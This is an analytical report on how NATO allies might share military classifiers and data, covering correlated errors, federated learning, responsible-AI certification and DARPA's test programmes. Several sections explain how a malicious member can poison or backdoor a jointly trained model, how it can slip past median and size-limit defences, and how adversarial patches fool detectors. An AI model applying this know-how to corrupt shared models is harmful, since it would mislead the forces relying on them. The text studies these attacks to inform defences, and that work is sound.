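Sharing a trained network instead of the images only partly protects the images. A network usually has a lower loss on its training images than on similar new ones. Someone who has the weights and a picture of a new launcher can use that difference to guess whether the network's owner had the same picture. The weights also make white-box attacks possible, so a leak from any ally would let an opponent test decoys against the real network on a computer.

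The model's owner could keep the weights and let allies send in their images for labelling. The allies would then have to reveal their images, and they would need a working connection, which a ship hunting submarines may not have.

### Error rates that no nation measured

Suppose one country contributes a radar classifier and another contributes a classifier for drone photographs. Each country has properly tested its classifier and found that it misses 10% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. The alliance still doesn't know how often the two classifiers fail on the same object.

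If each fails with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

For missed launchers this is 1% if the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 5.5% if *ρ* is 0.5. The error rates of the combined system also depend on what the software does when the classifiers disagree:

| Rule for flagging an object | Correlation of errors | Launchers missed | Other objects wrongly flagged |
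|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier is enough | 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either classifier is enough | 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Both must agree | 0 | 19% | 0.25% |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 14.5% | 2.6% |

In a region with 100,000 harmless objects, a headquarters that requires the models to agree and assumes their errors are independent would expect 250 false alarms. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would get about 2,600.

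Two allies' classifiers are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A camouflage net can hide a launcher from both countries' sensors, and both countries may have started from the same commercial network or trained on the same public images. Sharing data and models can improve every ally's classifier, but it is also likely to make the classifiers' mistakes more alike, which would make a second opinion from an ally less useful.

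Confidence scores have the same problem, because software that assumes they are independent can count one piece of evidence twice. If launchers and trucks are equally common and two classifiers are each 80% confident that an object is a launcher, the combined probability is about 94% when the classifiers are independent. If both are reacting to the same bright spot, the second score adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%.

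Allies can measure the correlation between two classifiers' errors by running both on the same objects. Among 200 launchers, independent errors would produce about two joint misses, while errors with a correlation of 0.5 would produce about 11, so a few hundred launchers would be enough to tell these cases apart. National test reports cannot replace this joint test, however thorough they are.

### Training together without pooling the data

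Federated learning lets countries train one network while each keeps its images at home. A central server sends the current weights to every member. Each member trains the network on its own images for a while and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ are the weights from member *k*, *n*ₖ is its number of images and *n* is the total. The server then sends out the average and the next round begins. A country with 1,000 of 10,000 images has a tenth of the influence, even if it owns all the pictures of snow. It could also gain influence by overstating its number of images, which the server cannot easily check.

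Even if a member keeps its training images to itself and shares only model updates, someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the images from it, as Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019).

The server is another weak point because, as Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues note, the whole system can fail if the server fails or someone attacks it. In peer-to-peer, or decentralised, learning, members do without a server by exchanging weights directly and averaging what they receive. This suits units with poor communications, and allies don't have to agree on whose server to trust. However, no single party sees what every member is sending.

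### How quickly can one member corrupt the rest?

The training can have a malicious member even if every ally is loyal, because an opponent could capture a vehicle that takes part in it or break into one country's computers.

Researchers in DAIS, an IBM-led research alliance of the US Army and the British Ministry of Defence, studied poisoning attacks on peer-to-peer learning. In *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019) reviewed recent research on attacks against distributed learning and added their own results on poisoning in systems without a central server. They summarised the work for the alliance's own meeting that autumn in *Investigating the robustness of peer-to-peer machine learning*. Neither public abstract gives any measurements, including how many training rounds an attacker would need, which would matter a great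 deal to a coalition deciding how often to check its models.

A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that one weight in the network is 0 for every honest member, while the malicious member always sends 1. If all *m* members exchange values in every round and the honest ones take the average, their value after *r* rounds is

1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ʳ.

It passes 0.5 after four rounds with five members, seven rounds with ten, and 22 rounds with 32, the number of countries in NATO. A larger group therefore has more time to notice the attack but isn't immune to it.

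In practice, the honest members also retrain on their own images, which reverses some of the shift in the weight. If retraining undoes half of the shift in every round, the weight in the group of five never rises above about 0.17. But retraining can correct only behaviour that the honest members' images trigger. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor, such as a rule that any vehicle with three reflectors on its roof is a truck. If no honest member has a picture of such a vehicle, retraining does not correct the rule, and the network's score on ordinary test images hardly changes. A customer would have as much trouble discovering this backdoor as discovering that a detector ignores a certain missile, the example De Marchi and colleagues imagined.

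Later civilian experiments by Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), described in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, tested such backdoors on several data sets and patterns of connection between members. When an attacker controlled 5% of the members, the backdoor succeeded 42% of the time and accuracy on clean data fell by no more than 2%, according to a Northeastern Global News article of the same title. If each NATO country were one member, 5% would be one or two countries.

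The attack became stronger when the attacker also made a few other members crash. A military opponent might have the same effect by jamming the radios of honest units. In the calculation above, jamming five of the nine honest members doubles the attacker's share of each average from a tenth to a fifth.

### Defences, and the ally with unusual data

Suppose a server averages one weight from ten members with equal influence. Nine honest members send 0.50, and an attacker who wants the result to be 0.80 sends 3.50. The average reaches 0.80 in one round. If the server limits each member's change to the weight to 0.10 per round, the average rises only to 0.51 in the first round. The attacker then needs 30 rounds to reach 0.80, provided the honest members' training does not pull the weight back. If the server uses the median, the middle value, instead of the average, the result stays at 0.50.

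These are examples of robust aggregation, which limits how far a few members can move the shared model. Other defences test the updates or hide them:

| Defence | How it works | Drawback in an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | The server shrinks large updates | A patient attacker spreads the change over many rounds |
| Median | The server takes the middle value of each weight | An honest country with unusual data has little influence |
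| Trial run | The server tests every update on labelled images | Someone has to share the images, and they may not contain the backdoor's trigger |
| Secure aggregation | Members add random numbers that cancel out in the sum | The server cannot inspect individual updates |

The median's drawback is a particular problem for NATO. If only one country has winter images, it may honestly send 0.90 while the others send 0.50. The higher value looks like an attack, and the median discards it. The alliance would then lose the data that made joint training worthwhile. A size limit still lets the country with the winter images move the model slowly, but it lets an attacker do the same.

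Secure aggregation hides each country's model update from the server, which also prevents the server from inspecting it. One country adds a random number to a weight in its update and another subtracts the same number from the corresponding weight, so the server can recover only the total. It cannot take a median or identify which country sent a particular value, such as 3.50. Cryptographic proofs can allow some checking by letting members show that a hidden update is below a size limit, but they require more computing and communication.

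DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* evaluates attacks by colluding members on a large scale and reports that its proposed defence, combined with secure aggregation, could reduce the risk. DAIS rated the work at readiness level 3, roughly a laboratory proof of concept on the usual nine-step scale. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), which the paper cites, gives a reason for caution, because a single malicious member got past two robust aggregation methods in that study, including the median.

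Peer-to-peer learning makes collusion easier. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) describes coalitions of malicious peers as a major threat, because they can back up each other's updates and get around local trust checks. A unit in radio contact with only four others can be outvoted by three colluders, even if the network has 50 honest members beyond its range. Allies would be wise to save the shared model every few rounds, so they can return to an earlier version when they discover a corrupt member. To choose the right version, they would have to know when that member was first compromised, which may take a long investigation.

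### Sharing for cyber defence

Cyber defence seems a natural area for sharing, since the same attackers target many allies. According to the Belgian Royal Military Academy's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, the STO task group IST-163 aimed to bring together NATO countries' knowledge of deep learning, find gaps between civilian products and military needs, share data, and pass the most promising methods on to armed forces. The group examined existing civilian and military techniques. No shared data set or comparison of national detectors from the group appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the countries shared.

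Network records are hard to share because they can show which software a headquarters runs, who writes to whom and when few people are on duty at night, which would help an intruder. Analysts can remove names and addresses, but an unusual address is often the clue that reveals an intrusion.

Exercises avoid much of this because the networks are invented. NATO's *NITECH* (2021) reported that the alliance's cyber security centre was collecting data from Locked Shields, an exercise in which teams defend networks against live attacks, and using it to train detection algorithms for NATO's real network. The work was part of a €70 million upgrade planned for 2020 to 2024. Exercise data are also easier to label, since the organisers can ask the attackers what they did. But an exercise packs many attacks into a few days and includes little of the unusual but harmless activity of ordinary users, so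 a detector trained on it could raise many false alarms on a working network.

NATO STO's *2022 Highlights Report* lists SAS-IST-162 among the year's projects. This STO activity drew lessons from a hackathon on a large exercise data set. At a hackathon, scientists can come to the data, so the owner doesn't have to send out copies.

### What allies had shared by 2026

The STO has wanted more shared data for years. IST-173 was its first specialist team to combine scientists from different committees with people from the armed forces and industry, and it called for shared labelled data. But the abstract of its report (NATO STO, 2022) mainly describes a research roadmap on a wiki that the committees could keep up to date. The roadmap starts from the "centaur approach", in which forces operate at machine speed while people keep meaningful control.

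Allies need to check whether they label data the same way before combining it. One navy may label a doubtful sonar contact "mine-like" while another labels it a rock. A network trained on both sets would learn a mixture of the two rules, and its errors might partly reflect the disagreement between sonar operators.

Undersea data is a promising place to start, and there is a pilot data space for it linked to the REPMUS exercises off Portugal. A data space is a set of rules and software that lets owners offer data to chosen partners without giving up control of it. At an exercise, several navies can record the same dummy mines in the same water, and the organisers know where the mines are. This would give allies the matched observations they need to measure correlated errors. Neither a list of the pilot's contents nor a study that uses them appears to be public.

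Most known sharing has stayed within single projects, such as the three data sets of SET-288, and the STO's 2025 highlights describe much the same pattern. CMRE collected new sonar images with outside partners that year and is working on a common format. No public source appears to describe a military classifier that several NATO countries trained jointly, with or without federated learning.

Allies could make faster progress by sharing tests before they share training data. A laboratory that they all trust could hold labelled images from several countries, run each national classifier on them and report how often two classifiers fail on the same images. No country would have to show another its images or weights. But the laboratory would become a valuable target for spies, and each ally would learn from even a bare table of results where the others' classifiers are weak.

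## Can NATO's principles of responsible use be turned into tests?

Reliability is the only one of NATO's six principles for military AI that engineers can turn into a fairly complete test. They can measure parts of the other five, but those principles mostly require careful procedure or human judgement. In 2022 NATO decided to write a certification standard based on all six, but four years later no finished standard appears to be public.

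NATO adopted the principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy, and the allies committed themselves to following them from development to use:

- Lawfulness: AI applications comply with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law.
- Responsibility and accountability: people develop and use them with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human is clearly responsible.
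- Explainability and traceability: they are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review and verification procedures.
- Reliability: each application has a well-defined use, and its safety, security and robustness undergo testing within that use throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and can switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.
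- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias, including in data sets.

The US Defense Department had adopted five similar principles the year before. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) reproduces the American text. Its reliability principle is almost the same as NATO's, except that the department promises to test a system's "effectiveness" rather than its "robustness". A robust system can perform steadily but poorly, so anyone who writes NATO's version into a contract has to add a minimum level of performance.

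Each principle mixes things that engineers can measure, things that a reviewer can check in the records, and things that someone has to decide:

| Principle | Engineers can measure | A reviewer can check | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Whether the software stays within set limits, such as a permitted area | Lawyers examined the system before use | Whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm |
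| Responsibility and accountability | Whether the logs are complete | A named person approved each stage | How much care was appropriate |
| Explainability and traceability | Whether a saved input and software version reproduce the same output | Developers recorded their data sources | Whether users understand enough |
| Reliability | Error rates in the intended use | Independent testers ran the tests | Which error rates are acceptable |
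| Governability | The time needed to switch the system off | Crews have practised doing so | Which behaviour is unintended |
| Bias mitigation | Differences in error rates between groups | Developers looked for bias and acted on it | Which differences matter |

Reliability is the only one of NATO's six principles that can be checked mainly by testing. Tests can show very little about lawfulness, because the harm an attack would cause depends on the target, the weapon and the time of day. Three of the principles use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". This wording suits a policy that 30 governments had to accept, but a tester can't use it until somebody decides what is appropriate for a particular system.

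### The standard that was due in 2023

On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one member from each country, and made the certification standard its first task. According to the board's founding summary, NATO wanted a process standard, which covers how a team develops and tests a system rather than what score the system achieves. A team that documented its data and held every review could therefore earn a certificate for a classifier that misses a fifth of all warships, unless the process also included setting and meeting a performance target.

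The board met on 7 February 2023 to begin turning the principles into concrete checks, "notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". NATO (2023) expected the board to finish this work by the end of that year.

By May 2024 the task had become broader. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation by one of the alliance's AI advisers, describes the board as producing "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices". In its revised strategy that July, NATO called for a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes. It also admitted that it needed to learn more about which testers and certification bodies existed and how mature they were, which suggests that no working certification scheme was in place.

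Pentagon official Matthew Johnson said that the US had worked with NATO to develop a NATO version of the US toolkit, but that this version was not public (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, 2024).

NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026, still lists the board among the alliance's active bodies. Its timeline shows that work on the standard began in 2023 but not that it was completed. The board may have finished the standard for internal use, but companies and parliaments can't read it.

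### Test centres and drone ranges

NATO's plans for testing became firmer over the same period. In 2021 it wrote that national AI test centres "could support" its ambitions through DIANA, its accelerator for companies with new defence technology. By 2024 it wrote that alliance-wide testing "will utilize" DIANA's centres, a change that Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out. By then DIANA had doubled its network to 182 test centres in 28 countries. That total doesn't measure how much AI the centres can test, since DIANA also supports companies in many other fields. There appears to be no public record of one of these centres testing an AI system against the six principles.

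The tests that NATO has publicly started mostly involve drones. In 2025 the allies agreed to adopt new products generally within 24 months, and NATO wants testing and integration to take no more than about 12 of those months. Six countries agreed to set up "innovation ranges" for this work. The Latvian range held its first campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026, according to ASDNews' *New NATO innovation range starts counterdrone technology testing Latvia* (2026). Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, tested drones and defences against them, as UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports. In July NATO still described the ranges as a pilot.

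Companies that test there may earn a NATO "innovation badge". When NATO announced the badge in 2025, Euronews (2025) described it as recognition for companies that had shown their products to the military. It has since become more like a test result. According to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*, a counter-drone system gets a score from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a border. NATO planned to award the first badges by September 2026.

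Scoring each use separately is close to what the reliability principle requires, and more informative than calling a product "trustworthy". But a buyer also needs to know the test conditions and the number of trials. If a system stops nine out of ten drones in testing, the buyer can be 95% confident only that it stops more than about 60% of such drones. The public descriptions of the badge don't mention legal review, accountability or bias, and some of the products may not use machine learning.

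NATO's Security Accreditation Board formally approves the security of AI-enabled software. It gave full accreditation to the alliance's Maven command system, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. No comparable decision on Maven's responsible use appears to be public.

### Turning "reliability" into a requirement

Suppose a navy wants software that labels ships in images from a patrol drone's infrared camera. The labels are "warship" and "other vessel". The navy could turn the reliability principle into this requirement:

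| Element | Requirement for the ship classifier |
|---|---|
| Use | Point out possible warships to a crew member, who checks each one before reporting it |
| Operating conditions | One camera model, ships 2–10 km away, visibility of at least 10 km, waves up to 4 metres, day and night |
| Metrics | Share of warships missed; share of other vessels labelled as warships |
| Thresholds | Below 5% missed; below 1% wrongly labelled |
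| Confidence | 95% for each threshold, separately for calm days, rough days, calm nights and rough nights |
| Evidence | In each of the four conditions, at most 5 misses among 208 warships and at most 5 wrong labels among 1,049 other vessels, on images that the supplier has never had |
| Accountable person | The programme manager approves the evidence; the patrol commander decides whether today's conditions are covered |
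| Expiry | New tests after any retraining or change of camera |

The thresholds determine the numbers of ships in the same way as in tests that allow no errors, except that here the navy allows five errors of each kind.

Testing the four conditions separately matters because a classifier could pass a single test with 52 warships in each condition despite missing five of the 52 on rough nights, nearly 10%. But separate tests require 832 independent sightings of warships, which the navy can't get by filming the same few frigates repeatedly. Separate tests are also harder for the supplier to pass. A classifier that really misses only 2% of warships would pass in one condition about three times in four, but in all four only about one time in three. A larger test with the same threshold would reject fewer good classifiers but require even more sightings.

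A classifier can meet the requirement and still be biased. Suppose a tenth of the other vessels are wooden fishing boats, and the classifier labels 6% of them as warships but only 0.4% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.96%, just under the limit. If people from one coast use most of those boats, they bear most of the risk from the errors. NATO's strategy mentions bias against traits such as gender and ethnicity, which a ship classifier never observes directly, so a reviewer who looked only for those could easily miss the bias against fishing boats. The navy would have to set a separate limit for these boats.

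None of the thresholds comes from the principle. A 5% miss rate may be fine if a coastal radar watches the same water, but far too high if the drone is a convoy's only warning. Someone has to choose the threshold and answer for it. The American toolkit distinguishes the person "responsible", who does the work, from the person "accountable", who gives final approval. In the ship example, the test engineers are responsible and the programme manager is accountable. Some ministries also have senior officials for responsible AI, such as the British officers who produced the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025).

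### Why "governability" is harder

Part of governability is easy to test. The navy could require that the crew be able to switch the classifier off within two seconds, and test this a few hundred times.

Noticing that something is wrong is the harder part. Engineers could plant faults in simulated patrols, for example by freezing the image or swapping the labels, and count how many the crew notice within a minute. If crews notice 90 out of 100, the navy has learned something useful about their training and displays. But the test includes only faults that engineers thought of, and the crews probably expected trouble during the exercise. On real patrols a serious fault might occur once a year, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

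"Unintended" behaviour is harder to test for, because testers need to know what the navy intended. Suppose the classifier labels a civilian ferry full of troops "other vessel". The label matches its training data, but the commander would still want to know about the ferry. Whether this is unintended behaviour depends on a definition of "warship" that the navy may never have written down.

Switching off a faulty system also doesn't always solve the problem. If the crew need 20 seconds to notice a fault and 12 to decide and act, a classifier that produces two labels a second will have sent out 64 by the time it is switched off. Those labels may already be on an ally's map, and turning off the drone's software won't remove them. A complete requirement would therefore include the time needed to find and correct them, so the test would have to cover much more than the classifier. Some systems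 are dangerous to switch off. A ship under missile attack, for example, may be safer with a faulty automatic defence than with none.

A task group of the STO's human factors panel examined the wider problem of meaningful human control of military AI and outlined methods of oversight, according to the trade publication GovConExec. Those methods would still have to be turned into thresholds before they could serve as tests. A navy could write a decent governability requirement by planting faults and setting thresholds for the share the crew notices and the time to recover. Meeting that requirement wouldn't guarantee that the crew would keep control in a situation nobody had rehearsed.

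### What the European and American guides offer

The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) addresses EU countries, most of which also belong to NATO. It offers "food for thought", not rules. Ten of its 16 named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. They know what engineers can test, but some work for companies whose systems would have to pass the tests.

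The paper proposes a process for buying AI systems and a way to assess their risks. It recommends a European collection of known AI risks in defence, a standard method for evaluating general-purpose AI, and new testing facilities. It also recommends more runtime assurance, which would help with governability, the principle that tests before use are weakest at checking. A navy would still have to decide what miss rate to accept from the ship classifier.

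The US Defense Department's toolkit is more practical for a project team. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), describes six activities, from setting foundations to monitoring a system in use. Teams write short "statements of concern" and track them through the system's life. For the ship classifier, one might be "The training images contain few ships in rough seas." The toolkit helps the team find suitable software among more than 70 tools and shows which roles should handle each task. Johnson and Hanna also describe "gates", sets of essential questions to consider before a project moves to its next phase.

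Because the toolkit is a self-assessment, a team that overlooks rough seas can complete every step without writing that statement. The toolkit is also voluntary, as CDAO acknowledges. Johnson and Hanna hoped to give it more force by adapting it for the reviews that autonomous weapons need before development and fielding, where a senior board could ask to see the answers.

The toolkit's name has changed too. It began as the Responsible AI Toolkit, and CDAO has since called it the Reliable AI Toolkit and the AI Assurance Toolkit. CDAO promises that the AI Assurance Toolkit will help with "potential risks", whereas it earlier promised help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". Both descriptions include the department's ethical principles.

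### Do voluntary principles bind anyone?

A sceptic could say that this changes very little, because each country approves its own weapons. NATO's principles leave national obligations as they are, and allies may use the Review Board's toolkits or ignore them. The board also has instructions not to create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI. On this view, a country that wants to field the ship classifier without testing it will do so.

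The objection is right about national weapons but weaker for NATO's own organisations. Their project leaders must periodically assess themselves against the principles, and will have to follow the certification standard once the board issues it. NATO can also attach conditions to funding. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) treats responsible development as a key consideration in the €1 billion fund's investments.

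Common templates can be useful even if nobody has to use them. Johnson argued in 2024 that if two countries' processes match, one "may not have to run" a model through its own process after the other has certified it. If ten navies each repeated the ship classifier's tests, they would need 8,320 sightings of warships instead of 832. Countries therefore have a strong incentive to record tests in the same way, even without a treaty.

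But this reply depends on allies wanting similar evidence, and American policy has changed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where it wanted to remove "blockers". A new board can waive requirements that aren't in law. The secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum deals with responsible AI separately from the blockers, although Defense One (2026) counts it as one. It redefines responsible AI, rejecting models with ideological "tuning" or usage policies that limit lawful military use.

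The same memorandum calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. If NATO spends a year testing such a model, American units may have replaced it before the results arrive.

According to ICDS, an Estonian research institute, European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would follow the common principles, but the US government has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy.

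American policy still includes testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and in June 2026 it gave agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. NATO and American policy therefore still share the principles of reliability and, roughly, governability. The memorandum does not list explainability among its required qualities, and the only bias it mentions is ideological.

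Terms that NATO and the White House share can differ in meaning. The White House defines robustness as keeping up performance "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas NATO promises to test robustness within the intended use. The ship classifier's 832 warships all fall within its stated conditions, so they would support a claim of robustness in NATO's sense but would not settle whether the classifier meets the White House definition.

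A template can make gaps in testing visible, though it can't settle such differences or show that the testers were honest. If the record for the ship classifier lists waves, visibility and time of day, a Norwegian officer can see that nobody tested it among sea ice, and Norway can run that test without repeating the others.

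## How does NATO's research compare with DARPA's programmes?

DARPA has run much larger experiments on trustworthy machine learning than NATO's research groups have, and it has released much of the resulting software for free. Its measurements soon became outdated because the systems it tested were obsolete within a few years, but its testing methods have stayed useful for longer, and NATO researchers have borrowed from them.

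### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, for example, was for research on AI that has to cope with the unforeseen. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), names a single programme manager, Ted Senator, and gives an initial set of goals and measures. The plan covered 42 months, in one phase of 18 months and two of 12. The last two phases were optional, so DARPA could stop paying a team that made too little progress.

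Some teams took a game or another task that AI could already do and wrote software that changed it without warning. Others built AI agents that had to notice the change and adjust. A government team would test the agents independently and prepare a military test. Contracts required the teams to share information with one another, so they competed less than people often imagine.

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers had often invented the surprises for their own agents, so the surprises were not really unforeseen. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme therefore also put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that tested them.

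An STO task group lasts about as long as a DARPA programme, but its members' own countries pay them, so the STO cannot cut off a member's funding for missing a target. The group may not have a numerical target.

The difference in funding is large even when a single DARPA participant is compared with a whole NATO task group. UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* describes the university's 3.5-year share of one SAIL-ON team's work. At $200,000 per researcher per year, the grant would pay for eight years of one person's work. If 15 members of a task group each gave a tenth of their time for three years, they would contribute four and a half years of work in total. Another team, from the University of Southern California and Purdue, initially received $1.2 million, according to USC Viterbi (2020).

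### Explainable AI: 12,700 people and no common test

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams developed ways for software to explain its output, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation.

DARPA had planned to test the methods on common problems, but decided it would be more valuable to let the teams explore a variety of tasks. The laboratory then scored how well each team had designed its user studies, for example whether the task and participants suited the question. This probably improved the studies, but it didn't rank the explanation methods. The psychologists also had to abandon a computational model of explanation and settle for descriptive ones.

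About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by the programme's second manager. Some 10,800 of them worked without supervision, for instance through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Turek lists these main findings:

- People prefer AI that explains its decisions to AI that only gives them.
- Explanations improve users' performance only when the task is hard enough for an explanation to help.
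- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of understanding an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Letting users give the AI advice raises their trust much more than explanations alone.

The third finding matters most to an analyst, but it's hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike. The tasks may account for the difference. People can quickly spot a mistake when a heat map highlights the wrong part of a photograph, but they may miss one when a fluent argument supports a wrong answer to a law school question. Turek's list can't settle the matter because it omits effect sizes and the number of studies supporting each finding. Its findings on preference and trust offer little evidence about whether people made better decisions.

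In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm recognises a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is useful for learning how a tool behaves, but doctors still have to overrule a wrong diagnosis even if they predicted it.

In another study, software compared the part of a picture that a classifier had relied on with the evidence the classifier had used in training, then corrected doubtful labels. Accuracy on similar-looking aircraft rose from 87.5% to 88.9%, which removed about one error in nine. This small gain was encouraging because DARPA had assumed at the start that more explainable models would be less accurate. However, only the software used the explanation, and no person read it.

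The results on backdoors are the most relevant to allies who share models. People using a tool from Carnegie Mellon University were better at finding corrupted classifiers than the automated systems of September 2020. The researchers also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger to use a backdoor, so one country could exploit a backdoor that another planted.

NATO's public studies of explainability have nothing comparable to these experiments, though XAI's participants were mostly not soldiers.

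### GARD: software for testing defences

DARPA (2019) launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected classifiers only against particular attacks known in advance. The agency wanted defences that would work against whole categories of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams under a four-year contract worth several million dollars.

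GARD's testbed, Armory, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks in a fixed scenario, change the scenario and run it again. Other laboratories can then repeat the test under the same conditions. DARPA (2021) explains that Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that began outside the programme. ART covers four kinds of threat:

| Threat | What the attacker does |
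|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data the model learns from |
| Extraction | Copies the model by studying its answers |
| Inference | Works out facts about the training data |

DARPA's *GARD* also offers self-study material with "test dummies", each representing a common idea for a defence, and a data set called APRICOT. APRICOT contains over 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places, designed to make object detectors report things that aren't there. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, found that such patterns are hard to make reliable outdoors but can still work, sometimes against a detector whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know. They also found that software could often flag the patterns as suspicious. These patterns were physical objects, whereas the published attacks on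 radar recognition existed only in simulators.

DARPA's programme page gives no measured results for the defences. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Turek as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. His claim about the defences calls for caution, because Croce and Hein, and later Nasr and colleagues, broke many published defences. A testbed is a more dependable legacy, because researchers can add new attacks to it.

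### Assured Autonomy: keeping the safety argument up to date

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to address a gap in ordinary certification. Engineers normally show that a system is safe before it is used, but a learned component may later meet conditions that their safety case didn't cover. The programme's researchers therefore combined checks during design with monitoring during use.

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues applied runtime assurance, with a simpler controller as backup, to an aircraft that uses a neural network to help it steer on the ground (*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2020).

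Another tool, *ReSonAte* (2021) by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, estimates how dangerous the situation is at each moment. It starts with a diagram that links a threat, such as an obstacle, to a possible accident, with the safeguards in between. The software then updates the chance that each safeguard will fail as conditions change. For example, an underwater robot that meets two obstacles an hour and avoids 99% of them in clear water would hit something about once in 50 hours. If murky water reduced the success rate to 90%, it would hit something about every five hours, so it could slow down or turn back to reduce the risk.

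CMRE's risk maps for mine hunting use a similar idea. CMRE has run them at sea, whereas Hartsell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car and a simulated underwater robot. Neither project has publicly shown that its risk estimates are accurate on a real vehicle in conditions nobody had planned for.

### SAIL-ON: measuring the response to a surprise

A SAIL-ON trial starts with a familiar task, such as a series of Monopoly games. At some point the evaluators change the rules without telling the agent. They then compare the agent with a baseline, a good AI system that has no special means of dealing with surprises.

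Holder and colleagues give formulas for two main measures. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two systems' combined performance after the change:

NRP = *A*₂/*B*₁ and PTI = *A*₂/(*A*₂ + *B*₂),

where *A* is the agent, *B* the baseline, and the numbers 1 and 2 mean before and after. Some invented results show why evaluators need both:

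| Case | Baseline wins before | Baseline wins after | Agent wins after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent partly recovers | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Both collapse | 80% | 1% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| The change does no harm | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The agent with the best PTI wins only one game in 25. A buyer who saw only that score would choose the wrong system.

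The evaluators also scored whether agents noticed the change. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent raises the alarm after the change and never before it. This rule is demanding because an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game has only about a 61% chance of playing 50 ordinary games without one.

SAIL-ON's most surprising finding was that agents could cope with a change without detecting it accurately. Some were resilient because they had never relied on the detail that changed. Identifying the type of change also helped little. This gives military buyers a reason to test performance directly instead of paying extra for a system marketed as able to recognise the unexpected.

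Several papers report good results in particular tasks. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) used sensor readings from four real homes to test software that recognises what a resident is doing. The test introduced eight kinds of change, such as visitors or dead sensors, which were kept from the software's developers until it was over. The paper's new method beat a leading existing one on all eight. The harder changes were often easier to detect because they reduced performance more sharply. But none of the changes involved an activity the software had never seen, so the test did not include the equivalent of a new type of launcher.

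Holder and colleagues concede that keeping surprises hidden behind the firewall makes it difficult for outside reviewers to verify results. NATO's restricted reports present a similar problem. They also found no way to measure in advance how hard a task would be, so how well one agent copes with new rules in Monopoly may be a poor guide to how well another would plan an air strike.

### What NATO borrowed

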